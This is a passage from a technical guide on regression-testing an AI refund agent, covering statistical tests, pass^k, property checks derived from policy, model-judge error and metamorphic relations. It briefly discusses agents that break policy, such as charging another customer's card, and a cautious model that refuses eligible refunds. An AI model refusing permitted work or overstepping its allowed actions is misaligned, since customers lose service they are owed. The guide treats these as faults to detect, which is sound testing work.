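After the runs, the team calculates a one-sided p-value, the probability of seeing a drop at least this large if the versions were equally good. Fisher's exact test gives this p-value and is safer than the normal approximation when pass rates are close to 100%. Bhardwaj's verdict is "fail" if the p-value is below α and the observed drop is at least δ. It is "pass" if the p-value is not below α and the test had enough power, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The power requirement prevents a team from getting a pass by running too few tests to detect a drop.

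If the true drop is exactly 10 points, the observed drop will be smaller than 10 points about half the time. Because the rule requires an observed drop of at least δ, setting δ to 10 points means it detects such a regression only about half the time, even with thousands of runs, rather than the 90% stated in Bhardwaj's theorem. The team can fix this by requiring a smaller observed drop, such as five points, while still using 10 points to calculate the number of runs.

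Testing the candidate against a fixed 90% threshold takes only about 102 runs:

n = [z_α·√(0.9 × 0.1) + z_power·√(0.8 × 0.2)]² / 0.1²

This takes fewer runs because it treats the 90% as known exactly. That is reasonable if the team set 90% as a requirement or measured it over a very large number of baseline runs, but not if the figure comes from 45 passes in 50 runs, since the baseline's true rate could then plausibly be 80%.

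### Running both versions on the same cases

Some requests are harder than others for both versions. Running the baseline and the candidate on the same cases removes this shared difficulty from the comparison and makes it more sensitive. The team then counts b, the cases that the baseline passed and the candidate failed, and c, the cases that the baseline failed and the candidate passed. Cases with the same result in both versions don't indicate which is better.

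If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the probability of getting b or more heads in b + c fair tosses. This is a one-sided version of McNemar's test (1947).

Suppose the refund team has 200 cases. The baseline passes 180 and the candidate passes 171, with b = 14 and c = 5. A test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.08, which isn't significant at 5%. The paired test's p-value is the chance of getting at least 14 heads in 19 fair tosses, which is 3.2%, so under this test the same drop is significant.

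The number of cases required depends on the flip rate, f, the share of cases on which the versions disagree. Kübler and colleagues' power formula leads to:

n ≈ (z_α + z_power)² · f / δ²

If 11% of cases go from pass to fail and 1% go the other way, the flip rate is 12% and the drop is 10 points. To detect that drop, the team needs about 103 cases, each run once per version, which is less than half of 215. The advantage shrinks as random flips increase. At the 11.5% flip rate in *WatchPoint*, detecting a two-point drop would take almost 2,500 cases.

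Kübler and colleagues tested the method on a Llama model with 25,282 benchmark questions. Repeating the same command flipped 1.3% of the results, and the test correctly reported no degradation. Storing some of the model's intermediate values at lower precision reduced accuracy by 0.79 points, and the test detected this with a p-value of 0.00002.

They also recommend removing cases that are unlikely to flip, since those add cost but no evidence. On one large benchmark, 5,604 of 12,032 questions never flipped in ten slightly randomized runs. The advice suits their problem of detecting small numerical changes to one model. It is riskier for change A, because a new sentence in the prompt can break a case that the baseline has passed every time. The refund team should keep at least some of its stable cases, especially those that test the $200 rule.

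### Stopping early

If the candidate fails its first five runs, there is little reason to run another hundred. The sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT, lets the team check after every run and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Bhardwaj applies it to agents by comparing two hypotheses, such as a true pass rate of 90% and a true pass rate of 80%:

1. Start a score at zero.
2. After a pass, add log(0.8/0.9), which is −0.118. After a failure, add log(0.2/0.1), which is 0.693.
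3. If the score reaches log(0.90/0.05), or 2.89, stop with the verdict "fail".
4. If it falls to log(0.10/0.95), or −2.25, stop with the verdict "pass".
5. Otherwise run the agent again, up to a maximum set in advance. If the test reaches the maximum, the result is inconclusive.

The boundaries come from the same 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power. Five failing runs in a row are enough for a fail verdict, and 20 passing runs in a row for a pass.

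In a worked example for these settings, Bhardwaj gives 109 runs for a fixed-size test and an average of 34 for the SPRT if the agent has regressed, but the formulas given with it produce about 190 and 54. The SPRT's 54 should be compared with the 102 runs of the fixed-size test against a 90% threshold, because the formula that produces 190 includes sampling error for two versions and allows for changes in both directions. The SPRT therefore needs roughly half as many runs if the agent has regressed. It saves less if the true rate lies between the two hypotheses. At about 85%, the average rises to around 80 runs, and a single test can take much longer.

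In Bhardwaj's experiments, the SPRT reduced the number of runs by 78%, but every run passed. The experiments show how quickly the method accepts an agent that passes every run, but they provide no evidence about how well it detects a regression.

The SPRT's stopping boundaries account for repeated checking, which ordinary tests don't. A team that keeps recalculating an ordinary p-value and stops when it falls below 5% will get false alarms more than 5% of the time. *CELEUS* (2026) gives the same warning about ordinary confidence intervals and uses intervals that stay valid whenever the team stops. Bhardwaj's release procedure doesn't account for this, because it uses the SPRT to decide when to stop and then applies the ordinary two-version test to the runs collected.

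As described, the SPRT compares the candidate with a fixed rate. To compare two versions, the team can run both on the same cases and apply the SPRT only to those where one version passes and the other fails. The test then decides between two hypotheses: that each version is equally likely to be the one that passes, or that the baseline is more likely to be. In either form, the cases should run in random order, because if the easy ones come first, the test may stop before it reaches the requests above $200.

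### Correcting for many tests

If a team runs 50 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, even when the candidate is exactly as good as the baseline. A rule that blocks a release whenever any test fails would then block nearly every release.

Bhardwaj uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across the set of tests at 5%. With 50 tests, the team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49, and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, and only the tests before that point count as regressions.

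The correction makes each regression harder to detect. The smallest p-value must be at most 0.001, and detecting a drop from 90% to 80% with 90% power at that level takes 478 runs per version instead of 215. It helps to choose the few most important slices before testing and apply the strict test only to those.

Kübler and colleagues also give ways to combine slices into one result. Their pooled test adds up b and c across all slices and works best when the damage is spread widely. Their max-drop test suits damage in one place, such as change A affecting only requests above $200. It calculates how many standard errors b/(b + c) lies above one half in each slice and takes the largest value. It then simulates fair coin tosses for every slice to find how often chance produces a maximum that large. Because the simulation includes all the slices, the result needs no further correction.

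### The chance that every run succeeds

An average pass rate doesn't show whether the agent is reliable on any particular request. The measure pass^k is the probability that all k runs of a case succeed, averaged over the cases. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds, which matters when someone can pick the best of several attempts, but a refund agent usually gets only one.

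If an agent has a 0.9 probability of passing each run of every case, its pass^8 (the chance that it passes all eight runs of a case) is 0.9⁸, or 43%. An agent that always passes nine cases out of ten and always fails the tenth has the same 90% average, but its pass^8 is 90%. Its failures come from one specific fault that somebody can look for, whereas the first agent is unreliable on every case.

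When a case has m recorded runs and c of them passed, the standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run passed:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. For nine passes in ten runs and k = 5, the estimate is 126/252, or 50%. The team then averages the estimates over all cases.

In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, one coding agent had an average pass rate of 34.4% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If all tasks had been equally hard, pass^5 would have been only 0.5%, so the agent must have solved some tasks nearly every time. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), one agent solved 18 of the 32 easy tasks at least once in three runs but only 7 in all three.

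Small drops look larger in pass^k. If every case falls from a 99% pass rate to 97%, pass^10 falls from 90% to 74%. Pass^k better reflects what happens to a customer who uses the agent often, but it doesn't make the drop easier to detect, because both figures come from the same runs and the noise grows too.

### When runs are not independent

All of these calculations assume that runs are independent, and the most common way to break this assumption is to run a few cases many times. Suppose the team runs 20 cases 11 times each and counts 220 runs. If half of the variation in results comes from differences between cases, those runs are worth far fewer independent ones:

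n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 220 / (1 + 10 × 0.5) ≈ 37

Here m is the number of runs per case, and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between cases. The correction applies when the team wants to draw conclusions about customer requests in general. If it only wants to know whether the agent got worse on those 20 cases, repeated runs are what it needs. To draw general conclusions, it should add cases, calculate the difference in pass rate between the versions for each case, and treat each difference as a single observation.

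Caching can also make a sample look larger than it is. If a provider or the team's own software returns a stored answer to a repeated request, 50 runs may be one run copied 50 times. Bhardwaj deals with this by varying the temperature and random seed between runs, but changing the temperature means testing a different agent from the one customers will use. Turning off caching for the test is better. The team should also reset the test orders before each run, because an agent that finds an order already refunded faces a different task.

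The model may change partway through a test too. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the names of their hosted models but had no record of which build answered each request. If the team runs the baseline on Monday and the candidate on Thursday, it can't separate the effect of change A from the effect of anything the provider changed in between. Running both versions in the same period, in random order, exposes them to the same conditions. Reusing old baseline runs reduces the number of new runs needed, but the team should first rerun part of the baseline to check that its pass rate hasn't changed.

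## Turning a prose policy into property checks

A pass rate is only as reliable as the oracle that decides whether each run passed. Ordinary code can be that oracle for most of the refund policy, once someone has translated the prose into rules that code can check against a trace.

### Properties, generators and shrinking

An ordinary test pairs one input with one expected output. In property-based testing, the tester states something that must hold for every valid input, and a program searches for an input that breaks it. The method became popular with QuickCheck, a tool from 2000 for the programming language Haskell. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, express what such a test checks as:

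for every x in X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

Here X is the set of possible inputs, pre(x) is the condition that makes an input valid, f is the program under test, and P is the property. Nobody can try every x, so a generator draws a sample of valid inputs and an oracle checks P on each. Hypothesis, a similar tool for Python, draws 100 inputs by default. When one fails, Hypothesis shrinks it by looking for a smaller input that still fails, so the programmer might debug a list of two numbers instead of fifty.

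A property usually checks less than an expected output does. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a sorting function whose output must be in order. A function that loses half the elements still passes, so a second property must require the output to contain the same elements as the input.

The properties should come from the policy, not from the baseline's behavior. In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent test 25 applications in two ways, once using properties it wrote from the requirements document before opening the code, and once seeing only the code. Together the two approaches found 169 distinct candidate bugs, and nearly 60% of them turned up under only one approach. Code that applies a wrong rule consistently will pass any test derived from that code. Checks inferred from the baseline's traces have the same weakness. If the baseline always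 grants refunds on day 31, the inferred check will count that as correct.

### The refund policy as checks on traces

*AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes each rule in three parts. *Given* describes the situation, *When* states the customer's request, and *Then* states the behavior the rule requires, prohibits or permits. For the $200 rule, *given* a verified customer and a coat delivered ten days ago, *when* the customer asks for $260 back, *then* the agent must call `escalate` and must not call `issue_refund`.

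The five rules might become these checks:

| Rule | Runs it applies to | What the code checks |
|---|---|---|
| Verify identity first | Runs with a refund | An earlier `verify_identity` call succeeded for the order's owner |
| 30 days | Runs with a refund | The refund came at most 30 days after the delivery date in the test database |
| Above $200 | Verified, recent requests above $200 | The trace contains `escalate` and no `issue_refund` |
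| Other customers' data | All runs | No reply contains data planted in another customer's record |
| Courteous and brief | All runs | Each reply has at most 80 words |

The first check takes only a few lines of Python-like code:

```
for i, call in enumerate(trace.calls):
    if call.name == "issue_refund":
        assert any(
            c.name == "verify_identity"
            and c.result.verified
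            and c.args.customer == owner(call.args.order)
            for c in trace.calls[:i])
```

The last two conditions are easy to leave out. A `verify_identity` call that returned "not verified" shouldn't count, and neither should one that verified somebody else. None of the five written rules requires the customer to own the order. Quan and colleagues found this gap in the agents of τ²-bench. A customer asked to add a bag to someone else's reservation, and the agent did so and charged the other person's card. On one of the two models they tested, 45 of the 89 bugs broke a rule that was in neither the prompt nor the tool descriptions.

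The checks should read the trace because the final database is often not enough to reveal a bug. In the same study, about 60% of the runs with a bug ended with a database that a correct run could also have produced.

For the data rule, the team can plant canary values, which are unique strings that should never appear in a reply. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) uses a fake social security number, 999-00-1234. The canary must be where the agent will see it, for example in a `lookup_order` result that returns two customers with the same surname. A search for the exact canary misses partial leaks such as "the number ending in 1234", so it helps to plant an unusual street name and an unusual product as well.

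Code can only check what the trace records in a usable form. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) applied code-only checks to customer-service runs from τ³-bench. In many of these runs, compliance depended on whether the customer had agreed to an action. The checks caught only 16% and 19% of the runs with violations for the two models tested. After the researchers added a tool that records the customer's consent as structured data, the checks caught 63% and 58%. Three language models had labeled the violations by majority vote, and human reviewers agreed with 27 of the 30 labels they sampled. Adding such a tool changes the agent, so the team should add it to both the baseline and the candidate.

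If code can check a rule in a test, the agent's tools can often enforce it too. For example, an `issue_refund` tool can reject any amount above $200 whatever the model does, although the agent may still promise the customer a larger refund that never arrives.

### Generating cases around the thresholds

Most of the useful test cases lie near the policy's limits. A simple generator for the refund agent could combine:

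- **Days since delivery:** 1, 29, 30, 31 or 90.
- **Refund amount:** $20, $199.99, $200, $200.01 or $500.
- **Identity:** the customer passes the check, fails it, or declines to give details.

That makes 75 combinations. For each one, the generator creates a matching order in the test database, gives a simulated customer the facts, and works out the required action:

| Situation | Combinations | Required action |
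|---|---|---|
| Identity not verified | 50 | No refund |
| Verified, within 30 days, up to $200 | 9 | Refund the exact amount once |
| Verified, within 30 days, above $200 | 6 | Escalate |
| Verified, after 30 days, up to $200 | 6 | Refuse |
| Verified, after 30 days, above $200 | 4 | Unclear |

In the last row, one rule requires a refusal and another requires sending the case to a human, and the policy doesn't say which takes priority. The team has to choose before it can test those four combinations. It can also write metamorphic relations for pairs of cases on either side of a limit.

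When a rule allows an action under any of several conditions, a test of the prohibition must make all of them false, since a case that fails one may still qualify under another. One τ²-bench airline rule allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or insurance covers the reason. Quan and colleagues derive six scenarios from this rule. Four permit cancellation and two prohibit it, one for a customer without insurance and one for a customer whose insurance doesn't cover the reason.

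Tests need to vary how customers present a request, not only the numbers. In the first round of tests by Quan and colleagues, simulated customers stated their request plainly and answered questions, and 504 runs exposed 6 bugs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Two more rounds, in which customers followed strategies such as mentioning an over-limit item only when asked or confirming an action before hearing the details, raised the total to 89. The share of runs with a bug also rose, from 1.2% in the first round to 7.7% over all three, so the extra runs alone don't explain the increase.

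However, by testing one rule at a time, AgenTest missed a few bugs that other test suites found, mostly in long conversations with several goals. *EDGEGEN* (2026) instead builds cases from combinations of rules. It accepts a case only if the agent's tools and database allow a response that follows the policy, so the agent never fails because no correct response was available.

Shrinking also works differently for agents because runs vary, so each simpler case needs several runs. Suppose the candidate wrongly refunds $731.42 for three items after a long, angry message. The team can remove the anger, then two of the items, then round the amount, and check each time whether the fault remains. If a simpler case triggers the fault in 30% of runs, a single run will miss it 70% of the time, but ten runs will miss it only 3% of the time.

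### Why prohibitions need matching duties

An agent that refuses every request never refunds too much, too late or to the wrong person. It satisfies every prohibition but fails at its job, like the sorting function that loses elements. After change B, a cautious new model could refuse more requests, and a suite that checks only prohibitions would show this as an improvement.

The refund policy's wording makes this mistake easy, because "Refund only within 30 days" limits refunds without requiring the agent to give any. AgenTest's oracle likewise treats "the agent may cancel" as permission, not a duty, so it doesn't count refusing an eligible cancellation as a violation. The team has to add a rule that when a verified customer asks for an eligible refund of up to $200, the agent must issue it once, for the right amount.

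Even with that duty in the suite, the overall pass rate can be misleading, because an agent that always refuses acts correctly in 56 of the 71 clear combinations above, or 79%. The generator should therefore draw eligible requests more often, and the team should report their pass rate separately. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) has a more balanced mix. Of its 132 customer-service cases, 71 require the agent to approve or refuse by rule, 34 require escalation, and 10 require an identity check before any action. In another 12, the customer misremembers something and the records contradict it.

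Some rules already state what the agent must do. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives the example of an in-car assistant that must close every window more than 20% open when the air conditioning goes on. The program stores this rule in four parts: a tool for reading window positions, a comparison, a threshold and a required action. The $200 rule has the same four parts, which are `lookup_order`, "greater than", 200 and `escalate`.

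A check can also pass because it never applied. If the baseline issues refunds in 60 of 100 runs and the candidate in 20, the identity check covers a third as many runs for the candidate. The team should report each check's pass rate alongside the number of runs it covered.

### "Courteous", "brief" and "whenever possible"

The team can make "brief" testable by choosing a word limit. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who first asks for a "concise" note about a film and later adds "not exceeding 100 words", which code can check. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, and a reply one word over it isn't a failure in any important sense, but a jump in the share of long replies after change B would still be worth investigating.

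"Courteous" is harder to turn into a property check. A search for insults misses a cold or condescending reply, and a rule that requires the word "sorry" passes empty apologies. Rehan names "be empathetic" as a requirement that is hard to test precisely. The team can break courtesy into narrower questions, such as whether the agent blamed the customer or ignored a direct question, but a person or a model still has to answer them.

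Ambiguous wording can lead two reasonable test writers to write tests that contradict each other. In Rehan's example, a user asks a data-analysis agent about "top customers". One test might require the agent to ask what "top" means, while another requires it to run the query immediately. The customer with two $130 chairs creates the same conflict, since one test might require an escalation and another two refunds. No prompt can satisfy both tests, so fixing one failure will cause the other.

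Change A adds another unclear phrase, "whenever possible". Before anyone writes tests, the team should clarify what it means with a few written examples, such as a $45 lamp that qualifies for an immediate refund and a $260 coat that doesn't.

### Having a model write the checks

Shankar and colleagues built SPADE, one of the earlier systems for generating checks from prompts. They reasoned that developers often add a sentence to a prompt after seeing the model make a mistake, so the history of edits shows which failures matter. SPADE uses a model to turn each edit into candidate checks, often more than 50 from a few edits, then selects a smaller set using examples of good and bad outputs. Across nine applications, it needed 14% fewer checks than simpler methods and had a 21% lower rate of false failures. The idea applies to change A, because the added sentence should produce at least one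 new check.

*PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) uses the current prompt instead of its history, extracting a description of valid inputs and a list of rules for the output. It then writes the opposite of each rule and generates tests from both versions. The opposite of the $200 rule would be "issue refunds above $200 directly", which might lead a test writer to invent a customer who asks for the money in two parts. On 22 prompts, tests from the opposite rules caused more violations than tests from the original rules in all four models.

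PromptPex handles only single replies, and its model judge receives the prompt and the output but not the input. The judge can therefore check the form of an answer but not whether the answer is right. If a prompt asks for a word's part of speech and the model labels a noun as a verb, the output still counts as compliant. About 89% of the extracted rules had support in the prompt, and many of the others filled gaps in it.

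Generated rules for agents contain similar errors. Of the 551 specifications that Quan and colleagues generated for three agents, human reviewers judged 88% correct. Of the 66 incorrect ones, 30 had no support in their source, 19 contradicted the prompt or the tool documentation, and 17 left out a condition.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules a model extracted from τ²-bench's airline policy and 13% of those from its shop policy. A rule to authenticate the customer first became a ban on every tool until authentication, including the tools that perform it, so the agent could not authenticate anyone. The refund policy's "before any account action" could produce the same deadlock if a literal translation also blocks `verify_identity`. Simple code can detect such deadlocks by comparing the tools a rule blocks with the tools needed to satisfy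 it.

Other errors show up only when the check runs. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, and the model turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues replayed the rule on recorded conversations that had ended successfully, and it blocked 47 of 49 legitimate requests. The refund team can do the same with its stored baseline traces. A check that fails on nearly all of them is suspicious, but somebody should read a few traces before deleting the check, because the baseline agent may really be breaking the rule. For example, the τ²-bench prompts forbid sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn, and agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this in 69% of AgenTest's plain test cases.

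This review is still needed when formal proofs are used. *interwhen* (2026) has a model turn policy rules into a formal specification, write checking code, and prove that the code matches the specification. The proof doesn't cover the translation from policy to specification, so if the model misreads a sentence, the code can pass the proof and still enforce the wrong rule.

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) warns that repeated translations of the same policy can produce different rules. The team should therefore generate the checks once, review them like any other code, and apply the same set to both versions of the agent. If the team generated new checks for the candidate version, a change in the pass rate could come from the checks rather than the agent. Even a reviewed check can raise a false alarm. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent write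 properties for 100 Python packages, and only 56% of the 50 bug reports they sampled were valid. Some behavior that looked wrong was intentional, and the agent had no way to tell.

### Test-Driven AI Agent Definition

TDAD goes further and uses generated tests to write the prompt itself. The team starts with a structured specification containing:

- the tools, their arguments and the ways they can fail;
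- the policies in order of priority, such as protecting personal data before being helpful;
- a decision tree, with the required action at each branch;
- the format of the agent's final response;
- optional examples that settle unclear terms;
- a list of faults to plant later, to measure how good the tests are.

One coding agent turns this specification into tests. It writes one test for each end point of the decision tree, then adds reworded versions and pairs of inputs that differ in a single condition. A test may expect a behavior only if the coding agent can cite a clause that requires it. The tools return fixed data with canaries, and the agent under test ends each turn by calling a `respond` tool that records its decision and its place in the decision tree. The tests can therefore check structured data without a judge or a simulated customer.

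A second coding agent writes the prompt. It runs the tests, groups the failures by cause, makes the smallest edit that addresses the largest group, and repeats. It sees only 40% to 70% of the tests. The hidden tests show whether the prompt works on cases that did not guide the edits. Rehan calls this process compilation, and it succeeds when every visible test passes.

Rehan tried this on four specifications, for customer support, data analysis, incident response and expense approval. Each had a first version and a revised version with two or three coordinated changes, such as a new tool or a stricter rule. Rehan ran three trials of each version, for a total of 24 runs, all with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each revised version, the prompt-writing agent started from the first version's prompt and saw only the new visible tests. Afterwards, Rehan also ran older tests for behavior that the revision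 should have preserved.

| Specification | Compiled, first version | Compiled, revised | Hidden tests passed, first version | Hidden tests passed, revised | Earlier behavior preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 97.6% | 62.5% | 94.2% |
| Data analysis | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 96.6% | 88.3% | 98.7% |
| Incident response | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 95.2% | 80.3% | 97.3% |
| Expense approval | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 100% |
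| All | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 97.3% | 77.7% | 97.2% |

The percentages cover only the runs that compiled, so the 97% for earlier behavior leaves out five of the twelve revisions. That figure is still encouraging because the prompt-writing agent never saw the older tests while making the revision. The revised agents did worse on new behavior, failing on average more than a fifth of the hidden tests even though they had passed all the visible ones. The customer-support agent, which is the closest to the refund agent, did worst. A team that edits its prompt until a fixed suite passes should expect a similar gap and keep some tests hidden during editing.

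Two of the five failed revisions had contradictory tests, and the other three ran out of attempts. Most had only one or two failing tests left. Rehan recommends repeating each test 10 to 50 times but didn't do so in this experiment, so some of those failures may have been due to chance. If a prompt passes each of 47 independent tests 99% of the time, it passes all 47 at once only 62% of the time.

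The hidden tests aren't fully independent evidence, because the same model wrote both sets of tests from the same specification and could have misread a rule in both. The model also avoided writing truly hostile or profane messages, so the refund team would have to write its own to test whether the agent stays courteous to abusive customers.

### What a model judge's errors do to the comparison

When code can't decide, many teams ask a model judge. Its errors make regressions harder to detect, even if it treats both versions equally. Two numbers describe them. Sensitivity, q₁, is the chance that the judge passes an acceptable run, and specificity, q₀, is the chance that it fails an unacceptable one. If the true pass rate is θ, then the judged pass rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, is:

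p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Suppose the judge has 90% sensitivity (q₁) and 80% specificity (q₀). A baseline with a true rate of 90% gets a judged rate of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 83%. A candidate with a true rate of 80% gets 76%. The ten-point drop shrinks to seven because judge errors multiply every difference by q₁ + q₀ − 1, here 0.7. Detecting the smaller drop with the same false-alarm rate and power takes about 566 runs per version, instead of 215 without judge errors.

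*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) solves the formula for the true rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

A judged rate of 76% gives (0.76 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7, or 80%. The correction restores the size of the drop but doesn't recover the lost precision. It also requires estimating q₁ and q₀ from human-labeled runs. If 90% of runs are acceptable, a random sample of 50 contains only about five failures, far too few to estimate specificity. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small.

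A judge is more dangerous when its error rates differ between the two versions. Suppose the new model in change B writes such confident replies that the judge's specificity falls to 50% on its runs. The candidate's judged rate becomes 0.72 + 0.10, or 82%, and a ten-point regression looks like a one-point dip. The team should therefore have people label runs from both versions without telling them which version produced each run.

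A low failure rate from a weak judge is little evidence that an agent works well. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that judges of transaction agents in live use caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. A judge like that could report almost no failures even when customers were running into many.

Judges work best on narrow questions that code can't answer. *Think Before You Act* (2026) turns a policy into separate yes-or-no questions for each tool that changes data, such as whether the customer made the booking within the last 24 hours. Quan and colleagues require the judge to quote the trace, and their program records no verdict if the quotation doesn't appear in it. They used code for 85% of the checks in their plain test cases. Human reviewers confirmed 83% of the violations their combined oracle reported, compared with 6% to 47% for the three other test suites.

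### Audits of automated labels

Code-based labels can be wrong too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared automated verdicts with expert review on 496 tasks from four tool-calling benchmarks and found 92 disagreements (18.5%). Some came from rigid code that rejected valid results, and others from judges that accepted work the agent hadn't done. On one benchmark, judging the same setup again changed the total score by 18.9 points, far more than most regressions a team would want to detect.

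The accuracy of an automated label depends on what it measures. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results, then compared automated labels with human review. The label for a correct final answer matched human review in all 67 comparisons. The label for whether the agent had verified its work matched in 67 of 81, but most of those runs contained no verification. Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The labeling program counted any repeated calculation as verification, even when the agent was stuck in a loop. Similarly, a check that only looks for a `verify_identity` call would pass a refund agent whose three calls all failed.

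Two people who labeled verification without seeing the automated labels also agreed poorly, with a κ of just 0.29. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports a similar problem on τ²-bench, where annotators initially agreed on only 65% of the labels for one of three criteria. Removing the disputed labels changed the ranking of the automated evaluators on that criterion. When people disagree this often, the team should rewrite the question before concluding that the automated judge is inaccurate.

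Broader questions about success usually give better agreement. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), people agreed with the automated label for task success in 89.5% of cases and with the label for the main error in 81.4%. *RideWay* (2026) used a panel of three judges, whose majority verdict matched a human's on 90.7% of 75 runs. Agreement was 93.4% when the panel was unanimous and 78.6% when it split, so the refund team could save time by having reviewers check mainly the split verdicts. Reviewers should still check a sample of the unanimous ones, because the judges can all make the same mistake.

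Some runs should get no verdict. In a chemistry test by Adeniji and colleagues, one model appeared to answer 52% of questions correctly, but the server had often mishandled its tool calls. The model scored 97% on the runs that the server handled properly. The refund team should record whether the rule applied, whether the run finished, and the evidence for each label. It should also count unfinished runs separately for each version, since a candidate that times out more often may have regressed in a way that the policy checks don't measure.

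## Testing with metamorphic relations

Property checks and model judges require someone to know what a correct run looks like. Suppose a customer writes that the seams of her new coat split after a week, and the refund policy doesn't say whether it covers wear. The team may not know whether the agent should refund her, but it can still test the metamorphic relation that the decision should be the same whether she asks politely or angrily.

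### What a relation requires

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a relation as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2

Here f is the system under test and x₁ to xₙ are its inputs. The tester starts with a source input, such as a stored customer message, and alters it to make one or more follow-up inputs. If the inputs satisfy the input relation Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the output relation Rₒ, and it is a violation if they don't.

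The method dates from 1998 and works for any software. For a function that squares numbers, the input relation Rᵢ could be x₂ = −x₁ and the output relation Rₒ could be f(x₁) = f(x₂). A tester can check that the two outputs match for any number without knowing its square.

In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) told GPT-4o that a glacier forms in an area called a cirque, then asked which geological features glaciers form. The model answered "unknown", which is right because the passage doesn't include that information. When they added random spaces to the input, it answered "cirque". Extra spaces can't change the correct answer, so at least one of the two answers had to be wrong, and a program could detect this without identifying which.

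*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition for correctness. A violation of a valid relation therefore reveals a fault, but an agent can satisfy the relation and still be wrong.

### Invariance and directional relations

An invariance relation requires the agent's decision to stay the same. A directional relation requires the decision to change in a particular way, or rules out a change in the wrong direction. The refund team could start with these:

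| Change to the input | Expected result | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the request or make it angrier | Same decision | Invariance |
| List the tools or help articles in another order | Same decision | Invariance |
| Add that the customer is moving house next week | Same decision | Invariance |
| Give the customer a different name in every record | Same decision | Invariance |
| Raise the refund from $150 to $250 | `issue_refund` becomes `escalate` | Directional |
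| Move the delivery from 40 days ago to 50 | A refusal stays a refusal | Directional |

Cho and colleagues screened 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations from 44 of them. The most common output relation is that the output should stay the same, followed by that it should change. Some are more specific, such as a rule that adding positive text to a review should make its sentiment score more positive. The catalogue covers 24 language tasks, including translation and summarization, but none in which the model calls tools. A team testing an agent can reuse the catalogue's ways of altering text but has to write its own rules about actions.

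Bhardwaj proposes four families of relations for agents:

- **Permutation:** reordering the retrieved documents or the list of tools shouldn't change the result.
- **Perturbation:** a little noise in the input shouldn't change the verdict, and a harder task shouldn't get a higher average score than an easier one.
- **Composition:** in a chain of agents, a correct intermediate result should lead to a correct final result.
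- **Oracle:** the output should follow a required format, respect limits stated in the input, and, for some tasks, stay the same when the agent processes its own output again.

Format and length rules are property checks because they need only one run, while the last oracle relation needs two. Its nearest equivalent for the refund agent is that a customer who repeats a request after receiving a refund shouldn't receive a second refund. Reordering the tools is unusual because it changes the agent's configuration rather than the customer's message. It's still worth testing because tool descriptions can strongly affect which tool a model chooses.

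Relations can also cover whole conversations and supporting documents. Zheng and colleagues describe Mortar, a framework that shuffles, removes or duplicates rounds of a dialogue. For example, removing a customer's question about opening hours from the middle of a refund request should not change the refund. They also cite a study in which small changes to people's demographic details broke up to a third of the relations tested on systems that retrieve documents. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) applies the same principle to file formats. For example, an agent that accepts receipts should treat a PDF and a plain-text copy alike.

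Directional relations are useful when the team knows which way behavior should move but not exactly where it should change. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) gives a formula for models that predict medical risk:

f(φ(x)) ≥ f(x) − ε

Here φ is a change such as making the patient ten years older, and ε is a small tolerance. For the refund agent, f could be the probability of escalating and φ an increase in the refund. The relation then requires that a larger refund doesn't make escalation noticeably less likely. It would apply even if the policy said only "send large refunds to a human".

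### Comparing actions and end states

Because correct runs can differ in wording and tool calls, Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, compares the state of the world after each run. Gupta's relations have two parts: a change to the task description, and a rule for how the two end states should relate. In most cases the rule is:

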